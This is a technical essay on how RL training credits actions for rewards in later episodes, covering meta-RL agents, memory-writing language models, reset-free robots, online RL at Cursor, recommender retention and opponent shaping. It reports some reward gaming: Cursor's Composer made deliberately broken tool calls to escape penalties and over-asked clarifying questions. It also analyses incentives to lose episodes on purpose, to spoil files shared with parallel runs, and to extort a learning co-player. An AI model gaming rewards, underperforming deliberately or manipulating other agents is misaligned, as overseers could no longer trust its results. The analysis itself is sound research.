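Differences in how varied the agents' play was explain part of the pattern. Jiang and colleagues sampled many games from each agent and found that single-episode training had narrowed the baseline to a few ways of playing each board, while LaMer's agent kept more of the original model's variety. Varied play helps when the agent can try again after failing. Much of the benefit carries over to the next episode through the agent's reflections. On MineSweeper, success within three attempts was 80.5% when only the reflections were kept in memory and 69.5% when only the record of moves was kept.

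They also trained agents with different cross-episode discounts. Intermediate values such as 0.6 led to the most success within three attempts on Sokoban and Webshop, while 0.9 did best on MineSweeper. At a discount of 1, the objective would be the chance of success within three attempts, again leaving aside any discount within episodes, so no other value could do better on this measure if training always found the best policy for its objective. In practice, a higher discount credits early actions with more of the later reward, which also adds more of the luck in later episodes to each update. A larger incentive to explore therefore may not produce an agent that explores better.

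### Counting successes and rewarding improvement

Other designers add up the rewards from a trial's episodes differently, which affects which sacrifices training rewards. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a simpler method, ORBIT. A trial has three episodes, and its reward is the number of episodes in which the model succeeds. The model plays four trials of each task, and the update compares each trial's reward with the average of the four. Every action in a trial gets the same credit. If the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1, and the update reinforces every action in the best trial equally, including those in the one episode that failed.

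This rule also credits actions in the third episode with successes in the first, which they can't have influenced. Like yesterday's gift in the game of gifts, this inherited reward cancels out on average but adds noise. The remaining credit has a cross-episode discount of 1, so early actions get full credit for later successes.

Lin and colleagues train on five games, including Wordle and blackjack, and test on two others, a maze and Mastermind. In Mastermind, a player has three guesses per episode to find a hidden three-digit code and learns after each guess how many digits were right. On the last guess of an episode, a player could enter a code that is already ruled out but would narrow down the possibilities more than any code that could still be correct. If eight codes are still possible and equally likely, this guess lowers the expected number of successes in the current episode by one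 eighth. Under ORBIT, the guess is worth making if it raises the expected number of successes in the remaining episodes by more than that.

Starting from Qwen3-8B, the ORBIT agent succeeded in 59% of third episodes of Mastermind, compared with 21% for an agent trained on single episodes of the same games and 27% for the untrained model. In the maze the figures were 55%, 45% and 22%. This is good evidence that the agent uses what it learned earlier in the trial, but weaker evidence that it sacrifices anything to learn it. Lin and colleagues report that larger models gained most in the third episode, and that success in the first could drop for the largest. They suggest that larger models may spend early episodes gathering information. But for this comparison they picked the saved version of each model size with the best third-episode results, which could favour versions that happen to be weak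 in the first episode.

Here too, a model that gives up a little reward in early episodes may simply be following instructions. ORBIT's prompt tells the model that it will face the same task over several episodes and should use what it learns in earlier ones.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, reward the agent for improving on its previous episode. A win is worth 10 and a loss −10. Episode $n$ then earns the difference

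$$D_n = R_n - R_{n-1},$$

with $R_0 = 0$. If one adds the differences for three episodes without a discount, everything cancels except the last result, $R_3$. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe the final episode as their objective and say that the agent has no incentive to do well in the first two.

Their updates, however, use a cross-episode discount $g$ of 0.6, which leaves the cancellation incomplete. In a trial of two episodes, an action in the first gets credit for

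$$R_1 + g\,(R_2 - R_1) = (1-g)\,R_1 + g\,R_2.$$

At $g = 0.6$, the first episode's result has a weight of 0.4 and the second's has a weight of 0.6. A loss followed by a win is worth 2, and a win followed by a loss is worth −2. A discount of 0.6 makes a later success worth less than an earlier one in LaMer but more in MAGE, because in MAGE an early success also raises the standard that the next episode has to beat.

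Three episodes bring a complication. The formula that Yang and colleagues print for a first-episode action adds the full return of each later episode, and the second episode's return already includes the third. Leaving aside the discount within episodes,

$$G_3 = D_3, \qquad G_2 = D_2 + gG_3, \qquad G_1 = D_1 + gG_2 + g^2G_3.$$

The third episode's improvement thus enters the first episode's credit twice. In terms of the results, this gives

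$$G_1 = (1-g)\,R_1 + (g - 2g^2)\,R_2 + 2g^2 R_3.$$

The middle weight is negative whenever $g$ is greater than one half. At 0.6, the three weights are 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72. Suppose the agent loses the first episode and wins the third. Its first-episode actions then earn 4.4 if it also loses the second episode, but only 2.0 if it wins that one. Read literally, the formula credits early actions for making the second episode go badly, as long as the third goes well.

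This may be a notation error. Yang and colleagues say that LaMer inspired their formula, and LaMer's sum adds only each later episode's own reward. In that version, the third episode's improvement is counted once, the weights are 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36, and no weight can be negative at any discount from 0 to 1. Only the training code would show which version was used to train the agent. In either version, actions in the second episode have their own return, which weights the second result by 0.4 and the third by 0.6. The agent therefore has no general incentive to lose the second episode while playing it.

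The next table compares how much credit an action in the first episode gets for a success in each of three episodes.

| Training | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-episode | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LaMer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| ORBIT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MAGE, formula as printed | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| MAGE, third episode counted once | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Suppose an agent can win either only the first of three episodes or only the last two. Under ORBIT, winning the first is worth 1 and winning the last two is worth 2. Under either version of MAGE, the values are 0.40 and 0.60. Both methods can therefore reward losing the first episode on purpose. LaMer ends the trial at the first success, so its agent never faces this choice, and even if it did, the two later wins would together be worth only 0.96, less than the first win. A deliberate failure would therefore be puzzling in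 an agent trained with LaMer but could be an ordinary result of training with ORBIT or MAGE.

Such cases may be rare in practice, because an agent that succeeds once has often learned how to succeed again. For example, an agent that has found its way through a maze can take the same route next time. The choice is more realistic against an opponent. Yang and colleagues also train their agent on noughts and crosses and a small form of poker, against opponents with different fixed habits, without telling it which opponent it faces. The agent could lose one game by testing how its opponent reacts, then use what it learned to win later games.

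Yang and colleagues report that their agent's success rate on Sokoban rose from 40.6% at first to 77.3% in later episodes, and they interpret the slow start as deliberate probing. But they count an agent as successful once it has solved the task in any episode so far. This rate can't fall, and it can rise even if the agent learns nothing between episodes. A lower first-episode rate than that of a comparable agent trained on single episodes would be better evidence of probing, though the doubts about LaMer's first attempts would apply to it too.

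The same kind of incentive can also produce very different results. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, LaMer's agent improved from 67.8% to 89.1% on Webshop over three attempts. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a LaMer-style reward, it improved by only about 0.8 points on that task. Their set-up differed in several ways, such as letting the model reason at length before it acted.

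### Sacrifices that agents fail to learn

Standard meta-RL can also fail completely to teach a worthwhile sacrifice. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) demonstrates this with a bandit whose first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The average reward across the other arms is 0, but some give much more than the first. The best plan over 100 pulls is to try a few unknown arms and then stay with the best one found. Four of the five agents trained with RL² learned to pull only the guaranteed arm, for a total reward of exactly 50. The average over all five was 56.1, while Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, earned 123.3.

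The problem begins early in training, when the agent can't yet use what it finds. In another of their tests, each randomly generated maze contains three marked locations, and each location has a 30% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth −1. The agent collects only the first one it reaches in an episode, so it loses 0.4 on average when it visits an unknown location. A skilled agent returns only if the location was good. It gains an average of 0.3 in each later episode this way, so two later episodes more than make up for the initial loss. An unskilled agent returns regardless and loses another 0.4 on average each time. Early updates therefore discourage exploring, and once the agent stops exploring, it can't practice using what exploration reveals. All five RL² agents in this test ended up turning on the spot and received a reward of 0.

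Norman and Clune tested this explanation by lowering the reward from the bandit's first arm from 0.5 to 0, so that trying another arm no longer meant giving up reward. The RL² agents then explored and did well. They got more reward than in the original version, even though the new version offers strictly less.

Norman and Clune mention AdA, a large meta-RL agent from DeepMind, as another possible case. Its developers noted that it always maximised the return of the current episode, not that of the whole series. Norman and Clune suspect that AdA may have difficulty giving up reward, and that its good results may depend on tasks that don't require it to do so, but they did not test this.

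Norman and Clune's own remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploiting policy learns to earn as much as possible in the current episode, using what earlier episodes revealed. The exploring policy gets credit only for how much better the exploiting policy does afterwards, not for its own rewards. This keeps training from discouraging exploration early on, when exploitation is still poor. After training, they try different numbers of exploration episodes before the switch to exploiting and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

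First-Explore earned 127.7 on the bandit with the guaranteed arm. It earned 0.47 in the mazes, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64. Another test used grids of hidden rewards between −4 and 2. An unknown reward there is worth −1 on average, and an agent has to revisit a good one more than three times to make up for the losses from searching. First-Explore explored in two of ten episodes, exploited in the other eight, and earned 2.0 in total, about ten times as much as the best standard method.

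Neither of First-Explore's policies learned to accept a loss for a later gain, although its running total in the mazes looks like reward sacrifice, falling well below zero before it rises. Training did not count the exploring policy's losses, and it ignored everything after the current episode for the exploiting policy. Norman and Clune made the trade themselves when they chose how many episodes to explore. They also warn that the exploring policy has little incentive to avoid penalties. A kitchen robot trained this way might damage the kitchen or endanger people while trying out a new recipe, even if its designers had set a large negative reward for such harm.

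## Persistent memory and environments that are not reset

An RL² agent keeps what it has learned only until its trial ends, as do newer agents that store a summary of each episode, such as the one in *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026). Other agents leave behind something that lasts longer. A language model may save notes in a file and reopen it in a task the next week, and a robot may work in a room that nobody resets between attempts.

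An agent whose files persist between episodes can affect its later episodes, but training may still give it no credit for doing so. Finding out whether training rewarded the agent for writing a file requires checking the reward calculation and the update rule, because the set-up only shows that the file survives.

### The same note under two kinds of credit

Suppose an agent works through a series of similar tasks and loses 1 point for every step. Writing a note takes 3 steps, and having the note saves 5 steps in the next task.

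If each task's return covers only that task, writing changes the return by −3 and the updates discourage it. The 5 points saved go into the next task's return. There they reinforce looking for a note and following it, but not writing one. If the return runs on into the next task with a cross-episode discount of $g$, writing changes it by $-3 + 5g$, which is a gain once $g$ exceeds 0.6. A note that saves 5 steps in every later task changes the return by

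$$-3 + 5(g + g^2 + \dots) = -3 + \frac{5g}{1-g},$$

and the threshold falls to 0.375.

A note helps only if a later task resembles the one it came from. If the next task does so with probability $q$, the expected gain in that task is $5gq$, and even at $g = 1$ writing the note is worthwhile only when $q$ is above 0.6. A designer can remove the incentive either by cutting the credit or by mixing unrelated tasks. Cutting the credit teaches the agent not to write notes even though they would help, while mixing tasks teaches it not to write them because they wouldn't.

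Some agents take notes because of their instructions rather than any reward. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, points out that in some systems a language model appears to manage its own memory, but a prompt drives the whole behaviour.

### Models that write for later questions

In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to maintain a store of facts from long conversations. For each new piece of information, the model adds, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing. A second model, whose weights stay frozen during this stage, then uses the updated store to answer a question. The first model earns a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. In one example, a user mentions adopting a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained model treated this as a contradiction and overwrote the entry about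 Buddy, while the trained model merged the two facts into one entry.

With Llama 3.1-8B and only 152 training questions, the system scored 45.0 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers, compared with 30.4 for Mem0, which relies on prompts. Yan, Yang and colleagues also trained the answering model, so better notes explain only part of the gain. A version trained only to imitate GPT-5's handling of the same data scored 42.8. A model can therefore learn to take useful notes without any update that credits the notes with a later reward.

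*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) spreads the credit over a longer stretch. Its model reads a series of conversations and edits its memory after each one. At the end, a fixed system answers questions from the final memory, and every edit gets the same credit for the share of correct answers. Every edit also gets credit for keeping the memory short, plus separate rewards for valid format and sensible content. Training used series of at most 30,000 tokens, but the model still built useful memories from series of more than 400,000, so its notes helped with questions that came far later than any rewarded in training. This is weak evidence of a longer-term goal, because the model only had to keep doing what it had learned.

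In both systems, later answers determine the reward for writing, but the writer has no other task, so it gives up at most a little reward for brevity when it writes a note.

The same is true of the system that Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026) present in *SkillOS*. One model, the executor, carries out tasks and never changes. Another, the curator, reads the record of each task and edits a collection of written advice for the next ones. For a group of $n$ related tasks, the main part of the curator's reward is

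$$r^{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{task } i \text{ succeeds}].$$

The sum leaves out the first task because no edit comes before it. All edits share the resulting credit, even the one after the last task, which can't help any task in the group. The successes credited to this last edit cancel out on average, like the inherited rewards in ORBIT, so they only add noise.

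On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the executor succeeded in 47.9% of tasks without advice, 53.1% with an untrained curator's advice and 61.2% with a trained curator's. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the curator on random sequences of tasks instead of related ones, the executor succeeded in 57.3%. Using random sequences lowers $q$ without changing the credit rule. Success fell, as expected, but the full method's results had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across runs, so the drop could be partly chance. The curator also earned reward for valid and sensible edits, which may explain why training on unrelated tasks helped at all.

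### When the writer also does the task

The case closest to the example of the costly note is SAGE, a method from *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). SAGE trains one model both to carry out tasks and to save reusable pieces of code, called skills. The tasks come from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as a phone and a music service. The model trains on pairs of similar tasks and can use skills from the first task in the second. The two tasks have ordinary rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, each from 0 to 1. Actions in the first task earn $r_1 + B$, where the bonus $B$ is 1 if the model completes both tasks and uses a skill from the first in the second, and 0 otherwise. Actions in the second task earn $r_2$, plus a bonus of 1 if the model completes it using such a skill.

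This rule never rewards the model for failing the first task on purpose, since failure forfeits the bonus. But like LaMer's objective, it can reward accepting a lower chance of success. Suppose the model would complete 70% of first tasks without saving skills, and that half of its first-task successes lead to a bonus when it does save them. Ignoring partial completion, the expected reward with saving is 1.5 times the chance of success on the first task. Saving skills therefore earns more reward as long as that chance stays above about 47%.

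Extra steps and tokens don't lower the reward in SAGE unless the model hits a limit, such as the maximum of 40 turns. A model that spends several turns writing a skill therefore gives up no reward if it still finishes the task. In tests, the trained model took an average of 16.0 steps per task without its saved skills and 12.1 with them.

Wang, Yan and colleagues also trained a version in which the model could still use the skills in the second task, but each task earned only its own reward. A third version gave both tasks a bonus of 1 whenever both succeeded, whether or not the model used a skill in the second.

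| Reward in training | Tasks completed | Scenarios with all three tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own result, plus bonuses for skills | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 |
| Own result only | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 |
| Own result, plus a bonus if both succeed | 67.9% | 56.6% | 15.7 |

The model in the second row still saved and used skills, though fewer than the one in the first. Several things other than later reward could explain this. Its prompt asks for skills, it had earlier practised on examples written by Claude, and it normally does the current task by writing a function and then calling it. The saved skills therefore don't show that the model cared about the second task, even though training gave the first task no credit for the second.

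The gap between the first two rows doesn't isolate the effect of crediting the writer, because the first version also gives extra reward for using a skill in the second task. Each row's average comes from repeated tests of one trained model, so the averages don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

More surprisingly, the model in the third row, whose bonus credits the first task with success in the second, used skills even less than the model with no such credit. Wang, Yan and colleagues suggest that many task pairs succeeded without skills early in training, so the bonus reinforced working without them.

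Other researchers try to assign credit more precisely. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) argues that giving every edit the final score rewards irrelevant edits and penalises good ones that accompany a bad one. These errors should average out over enough runs, but the useful signal is faint because an edit may matter only for one question much later. Hy-Memory's rewards instead depend on whether each fact can still be recovered and whether the model stored irrelevant text. *Mem-T* (2026) works backwards from successful answers and credits the memory entries that contributed to them.

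*Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) avoids the delay. Its model prepares notes from past experience at the start of the task that needs them, and the reward comes from that same task. Training therefore does not reward giving up reward in one task for the sake of a later one.

### Robots that start where they left off

A robot learning to close a door needs someone to open it again after every success. Such resets are easy in a simulator but laborious in a laboratory, so researchers have looked for ways to train without them. Without resets, each attempt starts in the state where the previous one ended.

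In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies. One attempts the task, and the other returns the robot and its surroundings to a state from which it can try again. The system aborts an attempt if the second policy's value estimate indicates that the robot is about to do something it can't undo.

When this robot breaks off a promising attempt, it is following a rule its designers built in, and it then tidies up because that is the second policy's task. Neither behavior shows that the first policy learned to give up reward in the present attempt for the sake of later ones.

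*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EARL, a set of simulated tasks for comparing learners in environments without regular resets. The paper distinguishes two ways to score a learner. In the *deployment* setting, the learner practises without resets, but its score depends on how well its policy would do from a fresh start. In the *continuing* setting, the score is the average reward over the learner's whole life. For a cleaning robot, the first measures how well it can clean a messy home, and the second measures how clean it keeps the home.

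If the robot puts its mop away and so starts the next job sooner, its continuing score rises but its deployment score doesn't, because every test starts afresh. Researchers use these scores to compare algorithms, and an algorithm's own updates may not optimize either one. If a learner's return stops at the end of each job, it gets no credit for putting the mop away, even if researchers later judge it on its lifetime reward.

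| Set-up | Can tidying up affect the next attempt? | Does training pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone resets the room after each attempt | No | No |
| No reset, return stops with the attempt | Yes | No |
| No reset, return runs on | Yes | Yes, if the discounted gain exceeds the cost |
| Separate policy for resetting | Yes | Yes, as that policy's own task |

Many set-ups fall between the first row and the third. Sharma and colleagues model occasional help as a probability $\epsilon$ at each step that someone returns the environment to a starting state. Ordinary training has a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, while they consider one every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps reasonable for real robots. If putting the mop away saves time $k$ steps later, the expected credit for the saving shrinks by a factor of

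$$(1-\epsilon)^k \, \gamma^k.$$

The first part is the chance that nobody has reset the room in the meantime, and the second is the learner's discount. If $k = 500$ and the room is reset once per 100,000 steps on average, the mop is still where the robot left it with a probability of 99.5%, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the update credits the robot with only about 0.7% of the saving. At $\gamma = 0.999$ it credits about 60%, although the robot's ability to affect the next job is the same in both cases.

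Without credit for later episodes, a robot can also fail to learn to avoid actions it cannot undo. Sharma and colleagues mention a robot arm that pushes an object out of reach, after which no sequence of actions can retrieve it. If the return counts only reward from the current attempt, an arm that has already earned that reward can push the object away without lowering its return, even though every later attempt will fail. In their tests, both standard methods and methods designed for learning without resets often got stuck in some part of the environment.

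Later reset-free methods have done better. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) reports a learner that matched or beat earlier ones on three of the four EARL tasks it was tested on. On two of them, it did at least as well as a learner with ordinary resets.

### Workspaces shared by parallel runs

Many language-model systems, including SkillOS and SAGE, use GRPO. Like ORBIT's update, GRPO compares each run's reward with the average for a group of runs at the same task. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* notes that if all the runs in a small group get the same score, the task reward produces no update. A reward from a later episode can therefore be included in the calculation without affecting what the model learns.

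Memory also makes the runs harder to compare. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) explain in *Memory-R2* that runs with different early edits are in different situations later. A run may include a good edit and still score below average because of something deleted ten sessions earlier. To correct for this, they take the memory from one run just before a session, repeat only that session several times, and compare the repeats. Adding this to ordinary GRPO raised overlap with the reference answers from 46.6 to 49.7 and reduced the share of needed evidence missing from memory from 10.2% to 6.7%.

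As long as each run has its own memory, these differences mostly add noise, because nothing one run writes can change another's reward. If the runs share a folder, a database or a web account, one run can change another's reward, for example by leaving a working script that the other finds or deleting a file that the other needs.

Suppose $N$ runs in a group share a folder, and one of them does something that costs it $c$ and adds $b$ to the reward of each of the others. Its own reward falls by $c$, while the group's average changes by $((N-1)b - c)/N$. Its reward relative to the average therefore changes by

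$$-c - \frac{(N-1)b - c}{N} = -\frac{N-1}{N}\,(b + c).$$

Helping the other runs makes the run look worse, by more than the reward it gave up to help. If $b$ is negative, the action harms the others, and the run looks better whenever each of them loses more reward than it gave up. The table gives the figures for eight runs, where the action gives up 0.1 of the run's own reward and changes the reward of each of the other seven by 0.2.

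| Action | Own reward | Total reward of the group | Reward relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a useful file | −0.1 | +1.3 | −0.26 |
| Spoils a file that the others need | −0.1 | −1.5 | +0.09 |

If the updates compared each run with a fixed baseline instead, both actions would count as a loss of 0.1. The group average creates an incentive to spoil files, which the rewards alone would not. Training reinforced the behaviour of the run in the second row, though it might look like malice because the run gives up reward and no other run gains. This incentive disappears if the affected runs belong to a different group, since their rewards don't enter the average. Designers who want to reward helping can have several separate teams work on the task and compare the teams' totals.

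This push matters only if some run tries such an action while the others are still in progress.

Giving each run its own folder removes the problem only if the runs have no other way to affect one another, so experimenters need to check that they are isolated.

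## Online and continual learning among people and agents who adapt

Some tasks, called *continuing tasks*, have no last step. A thermostat runs all year, and a video app recommends videos for as long as it has users. In these tasks, "beyond the episode" has to mean beyond what the training objective gives weight to.

### How far ahead a continuing objective reaches

The most common objective is the discounted return summed over infinitely many steps. Its weights, $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$, add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is called the *effective horizon*. This horizon is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 100, the same as if it counted the first 100 steps in full and ignored the rest.

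Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry only 63% of the weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore defines the horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, covering 95% of the weight takes 299 steps.

Because the weight on later rewards shrinks gradually, whether a sacrifice is worthwhile depends on the size of the later reward as well as its delay. In the game of gifts, with $\gamma = 0.99$, giving up 1 for a later 10 stopped increasing the discounted return at a delay of about 230 steps. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it increases the return for delays of up to 2,301 steps. A sacrifice in a continuing task is therefore puzzling only if it lowers the return under the discount used in training.

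Designers may choose that discount for how well the agent learns, so it often isn't a good measure of how far ahead they wanted the agent to look. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents had 5,000 steps to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid, and they did best with an effective horizon of 16 or 32 steps. In a task with four rooms and one large prize, a horizon of 128 steps worked best.

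For any effective horizon, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out, some task needs a longer one. The main alternative is to maximise the average reward per step,

$$\rho = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

A single loss of any size leaves the long-run average reward unchanged, while a permanent gain raises it however late it begins. The average-reward objective therefore favours giving up 1,000 points now to earn 0.01 more at every step from next year onwards. With discounting at $\gamma = 0.999$, that gain would be worth at most 10 points, even if it began at once. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) recommends average reward for continuing tasks, partly because setting $\gamma$ close to 1 makes learning slow and sometimes unstable.

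On paper, then, no later reward lies beyond an average-reward objective, although the end of the training run still sets a limit.

An agent's planning horizon can also move forward as the agent acts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) distinguishes the length of an episode from how far ahead an agent plans each time it replans. In the game of gifts, an agent trained on a fixed series of days has no reason to give on the last day, but one that plans two days ahead every morning never reaches a last day, so it gives every time.

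### Frequent updates and credit for later data

Some companies now train a model on its users' reactions, release the new version to them within hours, and train again on what they do next. As in a continuing task, the model's output today can change its users and so the data it is trained on tomorrow. But training gives the model an incentive to give up reward now only if it credits actions with their effects on later data, and updating the model often doesn't by itself do this.

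Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, has published the clearest example. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. As Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. In a simplified form of the reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25 and showing no suggestion gets 0. Showing a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing none if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The update is an ordinary policy gradient that uses the reward for that one suggestion instead of the return, and its formula treats the mix of situations the model encounters as fixed.

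Suppose a suggestion has a 20% chance of acceptance, but seeing it would make the user more likely to accept the next ten. Its expected reward is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8, or −0.05, so the updates discourage it. The ten later acceptances enter the next update, two hours later, but they reinforce the ten later suggestions instead of the first one. At least under the published formula, then, Tab's training updates the model often but gives a suggestion no credit for its effect on later data. Jain adds that the real reward is more complicated and accounts for jumps to other places in the code where the model can suggest more. That reward might give a suggestion credit for others that follow directly from it.

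The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. One would expect this change from a reward that scores each suggestion separately.

Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, is harder to classify. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours from one version to the next. Users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit. In live comparisons, edits from the newly trained version stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. If the reward also includes such signals, an edit gets credit for what happens some time after the response. But Jackson and colleagues describe no rule that credits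 an edit for the user's next task or for the data that later versions learn from. They expect feedback to arrive later as tasks grow longer, which would lengthen the period that the updates cover.

Cursor also reports behaviour that could be mistaken for patience. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions, which delay the work for the sake of a better result, instead of making risky edits. The questions benefited the model immediately, because the reward penalised bad code and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. In another case, Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls (requests to read a file or run a command), and the model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, abandoning the task but avoiding a penalty in the same interaction.

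Meta's chatbot is a simpler case. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples of whether users gave a response a "Love" reaction. The model predicts the reaction to that one response, so if a response earned fewer reactions but led to a better conversation next week, the later conversation would add nothing to this part of the reward.

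### When a recommender gets credit for the next visit

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, does credit earlier actions with later visits, using a method called RLUR (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*). A session lasts from when a user opens the app until they leave. At each request for videos, eight other models predict how the user would react to each available video, for example by watching it to the end or following its maker. RLUR sets the weight of each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals.

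The reward that matters here is the gap $T_i$ between the end of session $i$ and the start of the next one. Kuaishou learns the gap only when the user comes back, and then enters it as the reward for the last request of the earlier session. The discount between requests in the same session is 1, so every request in the session gets full credit for the gap. Between sessions it is 0.95. Each request in session $i$ therefore affects a total of

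$$T_i + 0.95\,T_{i+1} + 0.95^2\,T_{i+2} + \dots,$$

which training tries to make small. The effective horizon is 20 sessions. Had Cai and colleagues used 0.95 between requests as well, a request made 50 steps before the user left would have received only about 8% of the credit for the gap.

RLUR also learns from watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares, and weighs these against the gaps between sessions. For example, a recommender could show both halves of a story now, or keep the second half for later, which loses some watch time but brings the user back sooner. Counting only the current session's watch time would favour showing both halves, but RLUR's updates favour holding back the second if the shorter gap outweighs the lost watch time.

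People return for many reasons that have nothing to do with the videos, and very active users return quickly whatever they see. To reduce this noise, Cai and colleagues divide each gap between visits by its predicted length and train separate policies for more and less active users. The prediction serves a similar purpose to the baseline that could subtract a merely inherited gift in the game of gifts.

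One experiment compared different amounts of credit between sessions, using a simulator built from real user records. With a basic version of RLUR, users came back after an average of 2.001 days when the discount between sessions was 0 and 1.961 days when it was 0.9, a difference of about an hour. Even with a discount of 0, a session is credited with the gap before the user's next visit, so both versions let credit cross the boundary between sessions, and the comparison measures only the benefit of counting later gaps as well. The full method, which adds noise reduction and other changes, reached 1.892 days.

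In a live test lasting more than 100 days, Cai and colleagues split users at random between RLUR and an older method that searched for good weights by trial and error. RLUR's users opened the app 0.45% more often. Daily users were 0.2% higher, next-day retention 0.053% higher and seventh-day retention 0.063% higher. These effects are small, but Cai and colleagues say that a 0.01% difference in retention is statistically significant on such platforms. The two methods differed in much more than their credit rule, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from crediting return visits. They also don't report live figures for watch time, so one can't tell whether RLUR gave any up.

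RLUR has since become a standard baseline, for instance in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) and *SaFRO* (2026). Kuaishou also tested a later system that optimizes for the long-term relationship between viewers and video creators. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that this system raised weekly retention by 0.021% and average watch time by 0.131%. Because both rose, the averages give no evidence that the system traded one for the other.

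A company can also raise return rates without crediting individual recommendations with users' return visits. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) did this at Pinterest in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They first looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later visits. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted return visits, but shallow browsing over many topics did not after they adjusted for how much users had seen. The median time to return was also about 2.2 hours shorter for users whose sessions lasted more than five minutes, though they note that this is only a correlation.

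They then rewarded recommendations for saves, downloads and similar actions up to the end of the session. Live tests showed gains in retention. But a recommendation that cut the session short and brought the user back the next morning would lose reward under this rule. The designers considered return visits when choosing which behaviour to reward, but didn't include the visits as rewards in the updates.

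### Agents that shape how others learn

The other party may also be a program in training. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines *shaping* as acting to manipulate how a co-player learns. In experiments on shaping, two agents play a series of games, each of which might be 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. After each game, the co-player updates its weights to score better in a game like the one just played. Researchers call it a *naive learner* because it treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. The shaper's return is its total score across a whole trial of such games. The co-player's weights persist from game to game, so the shaper can score higher later by influencing what the co-player learns now.

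In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues use these payoffs for each round of the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 for each | −3 for the agent, 0 for the co-player |
| Agent defects | 0 for the agent, −3 for the co-player | −2 for each |

Suppose the co-player cooperates in every round and will keep doing so as long as the agent does too. If the agent defects for a whole game, it earns 0 a round instead of −1, but the co-player's next update makes it defect permanently, and from then on both earn −2 a round. With a discount of $g$ from one game to the next, cooperating throughout a long series is worth $-1/(1-g)$ and defecting is worth $-2g/(1-g)$, so cooperating is worth more when $g$ exceeds one half. At $g = 0.99$, cooperating is worth −100 and defecting −198. Under per-game credit, $g$ is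 0, so cooperating is worth −1, defecting is worth 0, and the updates favour defecting.

Real learners change more gradually, which gives a shaper more opportunities to influence them. Lu and colleagues trained their shaper, M-FOS, on trials of 100 games. Against a naive learner, it began with tit-for-tat, copying the co-player's last move, until the co-player cooperated often enough. It then alternated between outright defection and a form of extortion, in which the co-player still does best by cooperating but the extortioner gets most of the benefit. M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round, better than mutual cooperation. The naive learner averaged −2.14, worse than if both had always defected. Two naive learners playing each other in the same game, each with per-game credit, averaged −1.98.

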